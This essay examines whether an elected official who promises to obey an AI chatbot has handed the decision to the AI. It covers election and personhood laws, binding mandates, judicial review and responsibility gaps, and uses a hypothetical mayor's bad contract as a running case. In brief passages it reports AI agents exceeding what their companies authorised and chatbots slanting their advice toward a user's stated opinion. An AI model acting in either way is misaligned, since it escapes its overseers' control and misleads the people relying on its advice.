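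Professionals do overrule software in real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a randomised trial with 1,891 cases in which some judges saw a computer's assessment of the defendant's risk. Those judges followed the computer's recommendation 70 per cent of the time. The software didn't necessarily decide those cases, because a judge who agreed with it might have ruled the same way without it. Judges who saw the assessments made about as many mistakes over who would reoffend as those who didn't.

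The review found no sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and one study it covers found that the tools' influence faded with time. In a 2019 laboratory study in the same review, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants rejected algorithmic advice when the evidence contradicted it but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, so human overrides can introduce prejudice as well as correct errors.

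Checking also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A wrong answer to a puzzle takes a minute to find, but the councillor would have to read a traffic study to discover that it left out Saturdays, and she hoped to leave that reading to the AI.

None of these people had publicly promised to obey the software. A judge who rejected a risk score was doing an ordinary part of the job, whereas the councillor would be breaking the promise that got her elected. She would probably override the software less often than the judges did, although nobody has tested this.

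### Three answers to "who decides?"

The councillor would have voted no if the AI had printed "no", but that alone doesn't show that the AI made the decision. If she had promised to follow a coin, her vote would have depended on the coin in the same way. Most of us would then say that she had chosen to leave the matter to chance, and that nobody had decided whether the block should have shops.

Unlike a coin toss, a language model's answer can change for a good reason. If a new study shows that traffic will double, a decent model may change its recommendation and explain why, which is some of the weighing we expect of a councillor. However, the model doesn't choose its own instructions or documents, and its answer has no effect on the city until somebody with a vote acts on it.

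*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions: the system should respond to a human's reasons, and its actions should be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. The assistant can influence the chatbot but may not know how a change of wording affects it. The provider knows more about the model but has never heard of the block. The councillor may know the block well but have nothing to do with the chatbot. Perhaps no one meets both conditions. That would be a good reason to worry about the arrangement, but it wouldn't make the chatbot a councillor.

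Another answer is that the operator decides, since the assistant is involved in six of the seven steps. How much power this gives the assistant depends on how easily the model's answer changes, which can be tested. Suppose there are two fair ways to word the question, three reasonable sets of documents, two suitable models and two sensible system prompts, for a total of 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. If the model recommends the shops in 23 of them, the assistant had very little influence, but if it recommends them in only 12, the person who chose the combination also determined the result.

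An honest assistant might reasonably object that she didn't know what the other combinations would have produced. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards affects who gets the aces but doesn't decide it. But the assistant could try all 24 privately in an afternoon and submit the one she liked. She would then have decided the vote while appearing only to ask a question. The councillor couldn't tell from the answer whether the assistant had done this.

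The remaining answer is that the councillor decides, because she can always refuse. Only she can cast her vote, and promising to obey a chatbot doesn't force her to follow its instructions, so if she keeps that promise in the rezoning vote, she does so by choice.

A power to refuse is worth little to someone who can't tell when to use it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who oversee a system need to know that they may override it, be trained to spot its errors, face no penalty for overriding it, and have the relevant information when they decide. A councillor who has promised never to override the AI, and who sees only the word "yes" from it, doesn't meet most of these conditions.

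Reading the chatbot's reasons would help, but those reasons can be one-sided too. When Fu and colleagues included a user's opinion in the prompt, the share of responses that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 28 per cent. If the assistant has told the chatbot that the councillor likes the shops, the explanation she reads may omit the argument that would have changed her mind.

The least interested office-holder may get the worst advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a mathematical model of an AI that advises people on politics, in which better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. The result is theoretical and has not been observed in real chatbots, but it is bad news for an uninterested candidate like Landon Miller.

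Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. The councillor decides whether to follow the chatbot every time she votes, even if she has stopped thinking about it. The second decision is whether the block should have shops. She makes that one too if she has read enough to judge the chatbot's answer and would have rejected a bad one. Otherwise, the result comes from some mixture of the operator's choices, the documents, the provider's training and chance, and the 24 combinations would give a rough idea of how much each contributed. Who is to blame is a separate question, covered in a later section.

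### Would a better model solve this?

A supporter of AI-run candidacies could reply that most of these problems are faults in current software. The closed models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested changed sides much less often than the open-weight ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, rewording the prompt sometimes changed the smaller models' votes but hardly affected GPT-4o mini's. A future model might give the same answer to every fair version of the question and point out that the traffic study left out Saturdays.

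This reply is sound but incomplete. Such a model would remove much of the accidental influence of wording, order and chance, and it would leave a dishonest assistant fewer ways to cheat. If it also read every page of every report, it might know more about the rezoning than any human on the council. But progress doesn't remove every kind of bias. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger language models had a stronger political lean.

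But the reply only addresses how competently the model does what somebody asks, and control depends on who does the asking. A model that follows instructions perfectly gives more power to the person who writes them. If that person uses the system prompt to instruct the model to put local business first, a weak model might stop following the instruction halfway through a long report, while an excellent one would apply it to every vote for four years.

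If the shops would help the owners and annoy the neighbours, there is no correct answer for the model to find, so someone has to decide how much each effect matters. The operator can specify that balance in the system prompt or accept whatever balance the provider's training happened to produce. The councillor could also state the balance herself before the election, and voters could judge her on it.

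Greater ability doesn't guarantee that a system will follow instructions. In 2026, leading AI companies found that some of their most capable agents had gone beyond what the companies had authorised. A system that can search the web, write to residents and negotiate with the developer might do more for a councillor than one that only answers yes or no. But it would also take many more steps that she never sees, and her right to refuse would still apply only to the last step.

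## Does the law let an elected person follow an AI's instructions?

In most democracies, a councillor voting on a rezoning may follow her chatbot's recommendation or ignore it. No court appears to have ruled on an elected member who promised to obey an AI, so this answer comes from older rules made for other purposes. They cover who may stand for office, who must cast a vote, and whether anyone can force a member to follow an instruction. A mayor probably has less freedom than a legislator, because mayors also make decisions about particular people and contracts, and courts look more closely at how officials reach those decisions.

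### Who may stand for office

Election laws usually require candidates to be citizens of a minimum age, and many also require them to live in the area or to register as voters. The US Constitution, for example, requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25, to have been citizens for seven years and to live in the state they represent. Software can't meet these requirements, but a human who promises to obey it can qualify like any other candidate, because the requirements don't cover how a candidate intends to make decisions. Landon Miller could therefore file for Cheyenne's council while announcing that VIC would run his seat.

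Since 2022, several American states have also considered whether AI can be a legal person, meaning an entity with legal rights and duties. In Idaho, the first to do so, the House passed a ban by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, according to the record of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood", nor shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI or ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects.

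As that list suggests, AI was not the main target. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) treats both laws as a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of animals and nature. The Idaho sponsor warned her colleagues about trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

Legislators in two other states were thinking more directly about AI in government. Fear that digital systems would replace human government motivated a 2023 North Dakota law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). Bloomberg Law and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) both treat the law as a ban on AI personhood. But Liebman points out that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

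Under a 2026 Tennessee law, "person" in the Tennessee Code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks bills. The law's sponsors gave AI candidacies as one of their reasons. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) says chatbots had "appeared on election ballots" and mentions candidates in Wyoming. This is wrong about Wyoming, where the county printed Victor Miller's name and refused to print VIC's.

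Other states have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Ohio's bill is more detailed than any of these, but it has not moved past a House committee, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page.

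The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would stop an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or "other legal entity". A city is a legal entity, so the bill might prevent one from appointing a chatbot as city manager, but it would not stop a human manager from following a chatbot's recommendations. It makes the AI's owner or user responsible for any resulting harm, which presupposes that people will follow such recommendations. Its sponsor wants courts to hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

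These laws make little difference to an AI-run candidacy, because an AI would need more than legal personhood to hold office and doesn't need personhood to influence someone who does. A corporation is a legal person that can own land and sue people, but it can't run for city council. If Utah repealed its law and declared VIC a person, VIC still wouldn't be a citizen or a voter. A councillor who votes as her chatbot recommends doesn't give it any legal status, just as a driver who stops at a red light doesn't give the traffic light any.

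The laws would matter if somebody claimed that a seat or a salary belonged to the AI itself. The Miller campaign came close when it spoke of ceding a place on the ballot to VIC, but Landon would have held the seat. Because a human holds the office in these candidacies, the outcome of the Nonhuman Rights Project's pending challenge to Utah's law matters little to them. The Regulatory Review criticizes these laws for having no expiry date or way to take account of new research on AI consciousness. That may be fair, but the ordinary rules on age and citizenship would keep AI out of office even if all of them expired.

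### Who must cast the vote

Many legislatures require members to vote in person, or at least to cast their own votes. Under the current rules of the U.S. House of Representatives, members may not authorise anyone else to vote for them, and "no other person may cast a Member's vote". The House adopted an earlier version of this ban in January 1981, after its ethics committee reported on voting anomalies, according to the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

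If an AI is not a person, a member could argue that the words "no other person", read very literally, don't stop her from letting software cast her vote. However, another House rule requires every member to be present and to vote on each question, with a few exceptions, and software that voted in her absence would not fulfil that duty. The House also interprets its own rules and would probably reject the argument.

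Under Article 27 of France's *Constitution of October 4, 1958*, a member of parliament's right to vote is personal. A law may allow proxy voting in exceptional cases, but no member may hold more than one proxy. Under Article 3, national sovereignty belongs to the people, who exercise it through their representatives and in referendums, and no group or individual may claim it, which is a reason for caution about who exercises public power.

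The US House also allowed proxies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An absent member could name a colleague, who had to cast the absent member's vote exactly as instructed. The Millers' plan for Cheyenne would also have left the elected member no discretion, but the instructions would have come from a system that nobody elected rather than from another elected member.

Even so, Landon would have complied with a personal-voting rule by raising his own hand. Such rules govern the act of voting, not the reasoning before it. They would stop a councillor from giving a program her login so that it could vote for her. They also conflict with Victor Miller's hope that AI will one day no longer need a human assistant.

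### Whether anyone can enforce the promise

Constitutions in much of Europe forbid binding mandates, which are instructions that an elected member is legally required to follow. Article 27 of the French constitution makes them void, and Article 67 of both the Spanish and Italian constitutions frees members from them. Under Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law, members of the Bundestag represent the whole people, are not bound by orders or instructions, and are responsible only to their conscience.

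These articles protect a member's freedom to refuse instructions but don't stop her from following them. Italy's Constitutional Court made this point in judgment number 14 of 1964, on the law that nationalised the electricity industry. One objection to how parliament had passed that law concerned party discipline. The court held that a member of parliament may vote as the party directs but is also free not to, and that no law may penalise a member for voting against the party. If the same reasoning applies to software, an Italian senator could follow a chatbot on every vote and still be free to stop at any time.

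Germany's reference to conscience allows a stronger objection. A member who has promised to vote as an AI instructs, whatever she thinks, might seem not to be following her conscience. She could answer that she trusts the system as a matter of conscience because it reads more than she does, and a court would have great difficulty proving otherwise. It would have to examine why she voted as she did, and a free mandate is supposed to prevent that sort of inquiry. No German court appears to have considered the question.

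Britain has no written article of this kind, but judges and MPs have reached a similar position. Walter Osborne, a railway worker, objected to his union's compulsory levy for Labour MPs, who had to pledge to accept the party's whip. In a case reported in 1910, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in his favour. Most of the judges held only that the law gave unions no power to spend money on politics. Lord Shaw went further and held that the pledge was contrary to public policy, because MPs must be free to use their own judgement.

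In 1947, the House of Commons resolved that no MP should make a contract with an outside body that limits the member's "complete independence and freedom of action in Parliament". The resolution followed a dispute between W. J. Brown, an independent MP, and a civil servants' union that had paid him to represent its interests, then tried to end the arrangement because of his political activities. A committee had found that the union did not break the House's privileges.

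If Endacott had won in Brighton and signed a contract with his party to vote as its validators decided, the contract would have conflicted with this resolution. His promise to voters was not a contract, so the resolution would not have stopped him from keeping it. If he had broken it, a validator would have had no realistic case against him.

When the first U.S. Congress debated the Bill of Rights in August 1789, Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina proposed adding a right for voters to instruct their representatives. James Madison asked what would happen if constituents instructed a member to violate the Constitution, or if the member knew of a danger that they did not. The House rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 10.

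Madison's second question applies well to a chatbot. Suppose an assistant uploads the documents the day before the public hearing, and at the hearing the councillor learns that the developer has gone bankrupt. If the AI's instruction were binding, she would have to follow it even though it didn't account for the bankruptcy.

The US Supreme Court cited the vote of 1789 in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001), when it struck down a Missouri measure that instructed the state's members of Congress to support term limits. Officials would have printed a warning on the ballot beside the name of anyone who disobeyed. A state that printed "ignored VIC" next to a senator's name would probably lose for the same reason. The case concerns only federal offices, so it doesn't settle what a state may do about its own councillors.

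In Colombia, by contrast, voters who elect a mayor or governor give the winner a mandate to carry out the programme he or she registered as a candidate. Article 259 of the constitution establishes this rule, known as the programmatic vote. After a mayor's first year in office, voters who think the mayor has not carried out the programme can start a recall by collecting signatures equal to 30 per cent of the votes the mayor won. A majority of those who vote in the recall can then remove the mayor, provided turnout reaches 40 per cent of the valid votes in the original election. If a mayor won 10,000 of 25,000 valid votes, a recall would need 3,000 signatures and a turnout of at least 10,000.

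A candidate for mayor in Colombia could register a programme that promises to follow the votes cast on a platform like Gaitana's. This would probably be the closest thing anywhere to an enforceable AI-run candidacy, because voters would have a legal ground for a recall if the mayor overrode a vote. But nobody could use the programme to force the mayor to obey in a particular case, and it could not authorise anything unlawful. Redondo ran for Congress, where the programmatic vote doesn't apply, so his promise had only political force. No Colombian court appears to have ruled on a programme of this kind.

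### From the promise to the recorded vote

For the councillor in the rezoning vote, these rules combine as follows:

1. She files to run. The clerk checks whether she meets the requirements for candidates and has no reason to ask about the chatbot.
2. She wins and takes office. The seat is hers, along with its duties.
3. Before the vote, she asks the chatbot what to do. Members take advice from aides, lobbyists and spouses, and in general nothing stops them from taking it from software.
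4. She votes yes, as the chatbot recommended, and the clerk records the vote under her name. It normally counts even if the chatbot misread the traffic study.
5. If she votes no instead, that vote counts too. People who elected her because of her promise can campaign against her, but a court won't reverse her vote or order her to obey next time.

Because of the last step, the vote is legally hers, whether she read the reports or only the word "yes".

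A private agreement would be unlikely to change this. If Landon Miller had won and signed a contract to pay his uncle $5,000 every time he overrode VIC, a court would very probably have refused to enforce it, because it would penalise an official financially for using his own judgement. Prosecutors might also have investigated the payments, because they were tied to council votes.

### When following blindly could make a decision unlawful

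Courts interfere less with national legislators than with local councils. In *R v Waltham Forest, ex parte Baxter* (1988), English ratepayers challenged an increase in local taxes. Several Labour councillors had opposed the increase in a private party meeting and then voted for it in the council. The Court of Appeal upheld the increase. It held that councillors may give party policy a lot of weight but must make up their own minds, and that a vote may be invalid if a councillor gives up that responsibility.

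This is a problem for an English councillor who has promised never to override an AI. Her opponents could argue that she gave up the responsibility by making that promise. She could reply that she read each recommendation and agreed with it, which might be enough if she kept notes. Her reply would be much weaker if her assistant had only ever sent her one-word messages.

She couldn't rely on voters' approval of the arrangement, either. In 1981 the House of Lords ruled that the Greater London Council had acted unlawfully when it cut bus and Tube fares after promising to do so in its manifesto. The main reasons were the wording of the transport legislation and the cost to ratepayers, but some judges added that councillors must be willing to reconsider a manifesto promise in light of what they learn after the election.

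American law varies by state and by the type of decision. Courts usually treat rezoning as legislation and ask little about how members decided. But Oregon's supreme court held in *Fasano v. Board of County Commissioners* (1973) that rezoning a single site is more like judging a case, so the people affected are entitled to a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and a decision based on the record. If the shops were in Oregon, a neighbour could ask whether the councillor had considered the evidence.

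### Why a mayor has less freedom

Mayors make many more decisions of this second kind. They may dismiss a department head, sign a contract, suspend a licence or order an evacuation during a flood. They often decide alone, whereas a council member casts one vote among several.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the prices that the secretary of agriculture had set for their services. They said he had left the decision to others and had neither heard nor read the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and summarise the evidence, but the secretary had to consider it himself before he decided.

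On that reasoning, a mayor could let VIC summarise a 300-page report but not decide how to act on it. The rule is hard to enforce, though. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices disapproved of lawyers' questioning of the secretary about how he reached his decision. Most officials who sign a document without considering it can therefore keep quiet about it. Miller couldn't have kept quiet, because his promise was public. These were federal cases, and a Wyoming court would apply the state's own law to a mayor of Cheyenne.

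The law also limits how officials can delegate their duties. Statutes often let a mayor delegate work to a deputy or department head, who is also a public official with duties of their own. A chatbot is not an official, and its operator may be a private citizen. A supporter of the arrangement could say that using a tool isn't delegation, since governments routinely follow formulas. This argument is convincing when the rules leave little to judge, as when a city must accept the lowest bid that meets its specifications, but much less so when the mayor must decide whether a police chief deserves to be fired.

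VIC's instruction never to change its votes could cause a separate legal problem. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the House of Lords held that a public authority may adopt a general policy but must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An English mayor whose software could not change its answer would probably fail this requirement, though one who asked it again whenever a resident raised a new point might meet it.

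In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a question related to who decides when a human relies on a machine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend.

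A mayor in the EU who always followed an AI's instructions on housing applications would therefore struggle to argue that signing each decision made it a human one. The ruling concerns decisions about individuals and the use of their personal data, so it doesn't cover a council's vote on a budget. Article 22 also has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

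American states have been slower to regulate how officials use AI. One of the Oklahoma bills that stalled in 2026 would have required human oversight and public disclosure when state agencies use AI, according to HPPR. A rule like that would affect an AI-run administration far more than a ban on AI personhood would, because it covers how people use the software.

### Reasons, records and confidential papers

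Officials often have to give reasons when they refuse a permit or dismiss an employee. A chatbot such as VIC can write these in seconds, and may write them more clearly than a mayor would. Courts generally check whether the stated reasons are lawful and supported by the evidence, so they might uphold a decision if the mayor had read VIC's reasons, checked them and adopted them. If VIC had invented a regulation or misquoted a witness, the mayor's decision would be defective.

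The mayor's exchanges with the chatbot may also be public records. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. American records laws vary, but many cover documents about public business whatever their format. Residents of Cheyenne might therefore have been able to request VIC's instructions, the documents Miller gave it and any answers he discarded. These records would have been more useful than a camera pointed at his laptop. If a private operator kept them on a personal account, residents might have to sue to get them.

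A mayor sees personnel files, legal advice, sealed bids and police information, and uploading them to a commercial chatbot could breach a duty of confidentiality. But if the mayor withheld them, the AI would have to decide, for example, whether to settle a lawsuit without reading the city attorney's advice. Miller had promised to give VIC the full documents, but he could not always have done so lawfully through an ordinary ChatGPT account. Running a model on the city's own computers would avoid sending the papers to an outside company, but the mayor would still need to control who could read the files and the AI's answers.

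## Who answers when the decision goes wrong?

Suppose a city elects a mayor who has promised to do whatever his AI system advises, and a friend of his operates the system. A company offers to replace the city's street lights for $1 million. The system advises him to sign because a state grant will repay 60 per cent of the cost, and he signs the same day. But the grant closed a year ago. The friend had uploaded an old guide to it, the model treated the guide as current, and the mayor never phoned the state to check. The city gets its lights, but its budget is $600,000 short.

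Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision, answer questions about it and face a consequence. When an ordinary mayor signs a bad contract, one person can usually do all three. In this example, those abilities are split between different parties.

### Five parties and one bad contract

The mayor is the easiest person to identify, and the council can summon him, newspapers can criticise him and voters can remove him. But when the council asks why he signed, he can only answer that the system advised it and he had promised to obey. That answer truthfully explains his own conduct, but the council learns almost nothing from it about the decision on the lights.

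His friend, the operator, can explain more, because she knows which guide she uploaded and what the system prompt contained. If she works for the city, the council can question her and the city can dismiss her. If she is a volunteer, the council may need a subpoena to question her, and she has no job to lose or fee to return. A paid contractor is somewhere in between, because the city has a contract with her and may be able to recover her fee. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for an AI-assisted government report that contained invented references.

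The model provider knows how it trained the model but can't readily explain one sentence about a grant. Recovering much money from the provider would also be hard. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the past year. Someone with a $20-a-month subscription could recover at most $240 if a court enforced the limit. Warnings also help providers. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's lawsuit over a false statement from ChatGPT, partly because the company tells users that the chatbot makes mistakes.

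Anyone can ask the AI to explain its advice, but its answer may not describe what led to the advice. It has no salary or reputation to lose. The operator can switch it off or change its instructions, but that is a repair rather than a punishment. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a bereaved passenger wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Some philosophers are more open to the idea. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) cites Christian List's view that AI systems might bear responsibility in the way that organisations do. But an organisation, unlike an AI, has money that a court can order it to pay and managers who care about losing it.

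The voters chose the arrangement, and they are the only party certain to pay for it. In a city of 60,000 people, the missing money comes to $10 per person, including those who voted against the mayor. But nobody can question an electorate about a secret ballot, and everyone else should be answering to the voters.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

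1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
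3. A machine that learns can do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted.
4. Neither of them then has enough control, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, which costs her firm a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. He thought people would not give up such machines, so they would have to find some way to deal with this gap in responsibility, both legally and morally.

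The third step still applies to the mayor's chatbot, although, unlike the lift, the chatbot probably doesn't retrain itself between contracts. Nobody wrote a rule that made the model treat an old guide as current, and its developers could not have predicted that it would.

The argument is weaker on how much a person has to foresee. Nobody could have predicted this particular false statement, but everyone involved knew that chatbots produce false statements. Matthias considered a similar point in a footnote, writing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, that doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help us decide who is responsible.

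A mayor doesn't need a guarantee, though. A known error rate is a reason to check. Suppose 3 per cent of the system's factual claims are false, errors are independent, and its advice on a typical contract rests on ten claims. The chance that at least one is false is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

A mayor who signs twenty such contracts a year should therefore expect about five to be based on false information. Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning. By the same reasoning, a mayor who adopts a system he knows is unreliable can be responsible for adopting it, even if he couldn't have foreseen a particular mistake.

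The problem of many hands is a separate difficulty. The friend, the provider and the mayor each contributed to the loss, and each can blame the others. The friend thinks the model should have noticed the date, the provider tells users to check what they read, and the mayor had promised not to second-guess the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that bureaucracies and companies created this problem long before AI, and that AI makes it worse.

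They also argue that philosophers have been using one name for four different gaps. Matthias worried about the gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. The others are gaps in moral accountability, where people can't explain their actions to one another; in public accountability, where officials can't explain theirs to citizens; and in active responsibility, where people don't see it as their job to prevent harm.

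The first gap is small in the case of the contract because several people were careless. The last is large, since the mayor and his friend each assumed that checking the grant was somebody else's job. The gap in public accountability is also large. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moves discretion from the official who deals with the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work is hard for outsiders to examine. The mayor's friend is in much the same position, except that the system involved is a chatbot rather than a welfare database.

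### When the nearest human takes the blame

People may also blame someone too quickly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which the public blamed the nearest human for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The term compares that person to a car's crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology much as a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

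One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and its other readings led the operators to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and its designers had built a control room that hid what was going on.

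Elish also mentions the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment years later.

The mayor deserves a good deal more blame than the plant's operators did. Like them, he saw only what a machine showed him, but he could have phoned the state, while they had no way to see the water level. He had also won his job by promising not to use his own judgement.

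Blaming the mayor can protect other people, even when he deserves the blame. If the council censures him and stops there, nobody examines his friend's work or the provider's model. This could make a figurehead attractive to somebody who wants to run a city without answering for it.

### The reply that the mayor chose this

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma in which neither option leaves a gap. Either we can trace a machine's action back to a human, who is then responsible, or we can't, in which case nobody is a suitable target for blame and we are wrong to insist that somebody must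 be.

The second half of the dilemma would be little comfort to a city that has lost $600,000, but the first half easily covers the mayor. Himmelreich argues that a commander has enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm they do. The mayor had more control, because the contract needed his signature, whereas an autonomous weapon may fire without further approval.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines the gap as the set of outcomes for which no single participant is individually responsible. Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone has perfect information, a procedure avoids the gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which roughly means that it puts one person in sole charge. If being responsible means having been able to prevent the outcome, a council vote of seven to two leaves a gap, since no member of the majority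 could have changed the result alone. There is no gap when a mayor signs alone, because he could have refused. By this measure, a figurehead mayor is easier to hold responsible than a council that studies the decision carefully. But a figurehead mayor doesn't have perfect information, and the result is less clear-cut without it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the real problem is that too many people are responsible. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

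By this test the mayor, his friend and many of the provider's engineers must all answer for the contract, and none of them is excused because others were involved. Kiener accepts that this creates a new problem, because we can't realistically pursue everyone and picking out a few would be arbitrary. One solution he discusses is for somebody to volunteer, which makes it fair to hold that person to account.

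A candidate could agree before the election to take responsibility for the AI's decisions. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest something similar for military robots. A person of high standing would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots did, in return for the prestige of the office. This arrangement suits an AI-run candidacy because voters could refuse to elect anyone who wouldn't agree to it. It would work best with candidates who value the office. Landon Miller said he didn't care about politics, so losing the office would have mattered little to him.

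Danaher goes further than the others and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He argues that some choices are tragic because every option violates a real obligation, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. In some of these cases, though not all, he thinks handing the choice to a machine can spare people a burden that more thought would not remove. A mayor's choice of which of two fire stations to close might be such a case, although the residents who lose theirs would probably still want a person to tell them why. The street light decision was different because it depended on whether the grant was open, a factual question that one phone call would have settled.

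### Finding out what went wrong

The mayor therefore deserves much of the blame, and Matthias's argument doesn't excuse him. But suppose the council censures him, he apologises and nothing else is done. The old guide is still among the system's documents, so next month the system recommends new boilers for the library, to be paid for with the same grant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make this account harder to give. In this case an auditor with complete records could get quite far by changing one thing at a time:

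1. Take out the old guide and ask the system again. If it now advises against the contract, the guide mattered.
2. Put the guide back and add an instruction to check that every grant is still open. If the system catches the mistake, a better prompt would have prevented the loss.
3. Restore the original prompt and try another model. If that model notices the date, the choice of model mattered.
4. Give the same papers to experienced officials from other cities. If most of them would have phoned the state, the mayor should have done so too.

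The auditor would need to run each of the first three tests several times, because the output varies. More than one test could be positive, since the loss had several causes.

An AI can be easier to investigate than a mayor because investigators can rerun its decision with one page of information removed, which they can't do with a person's memory. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, makes a related argument about military commanders. It argues that decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. The paper adds that such a record doesn't absolve the commander, because it supplies the evidence for holding him responsible.

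Someone has to keep the records, however. If the friend worked from a personal account and deleted the conversation, the auditor can't rerun it. The provider may also have retired the model by then. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that governments are more willing to set expectations for other people's AI than to accept the same scrutiny of their own. It recommends public registers, disclosure of decisions in which AI played a part, and accessible ways for people to seek redress. A city could go further and withhold payment on any large contract until the mayor publishes the prompt, the documents and every answer.

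Records help after the money has gone, but beforehand it helps more to have somebody read the original documents. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, includes an account of a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she hadn't checked, the person in her care might not have received the right care plan. This is one participant's anecdote, but others in the study also worried that public servants trust AI output too readily. A mayor who promises never to override the system is giving up this kind of check.

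### What an election can punish

Voters can vote the mayor out. With an ordinary politician, the prospect of losing encourages care, and a loss removes someone who has shown poor judgement. Both effects depend on the politician's own judgement having shaped the decision. The mayor's software cannot fear defeat, and it still exists after he leaves office. His friend can look for another candidate, much as VIC returned with Landon Miller after Victor's defeat. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that if people get used to trusting a particular AI to settle disputes, the habit could outlive the AI's owner.

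Voters could instead reject every candidate who promises to follow the system's instructions. But as with VIC, the software can change while the name stays the same, so voters might reject or re-elect a system based on the record of a version no longer in use.

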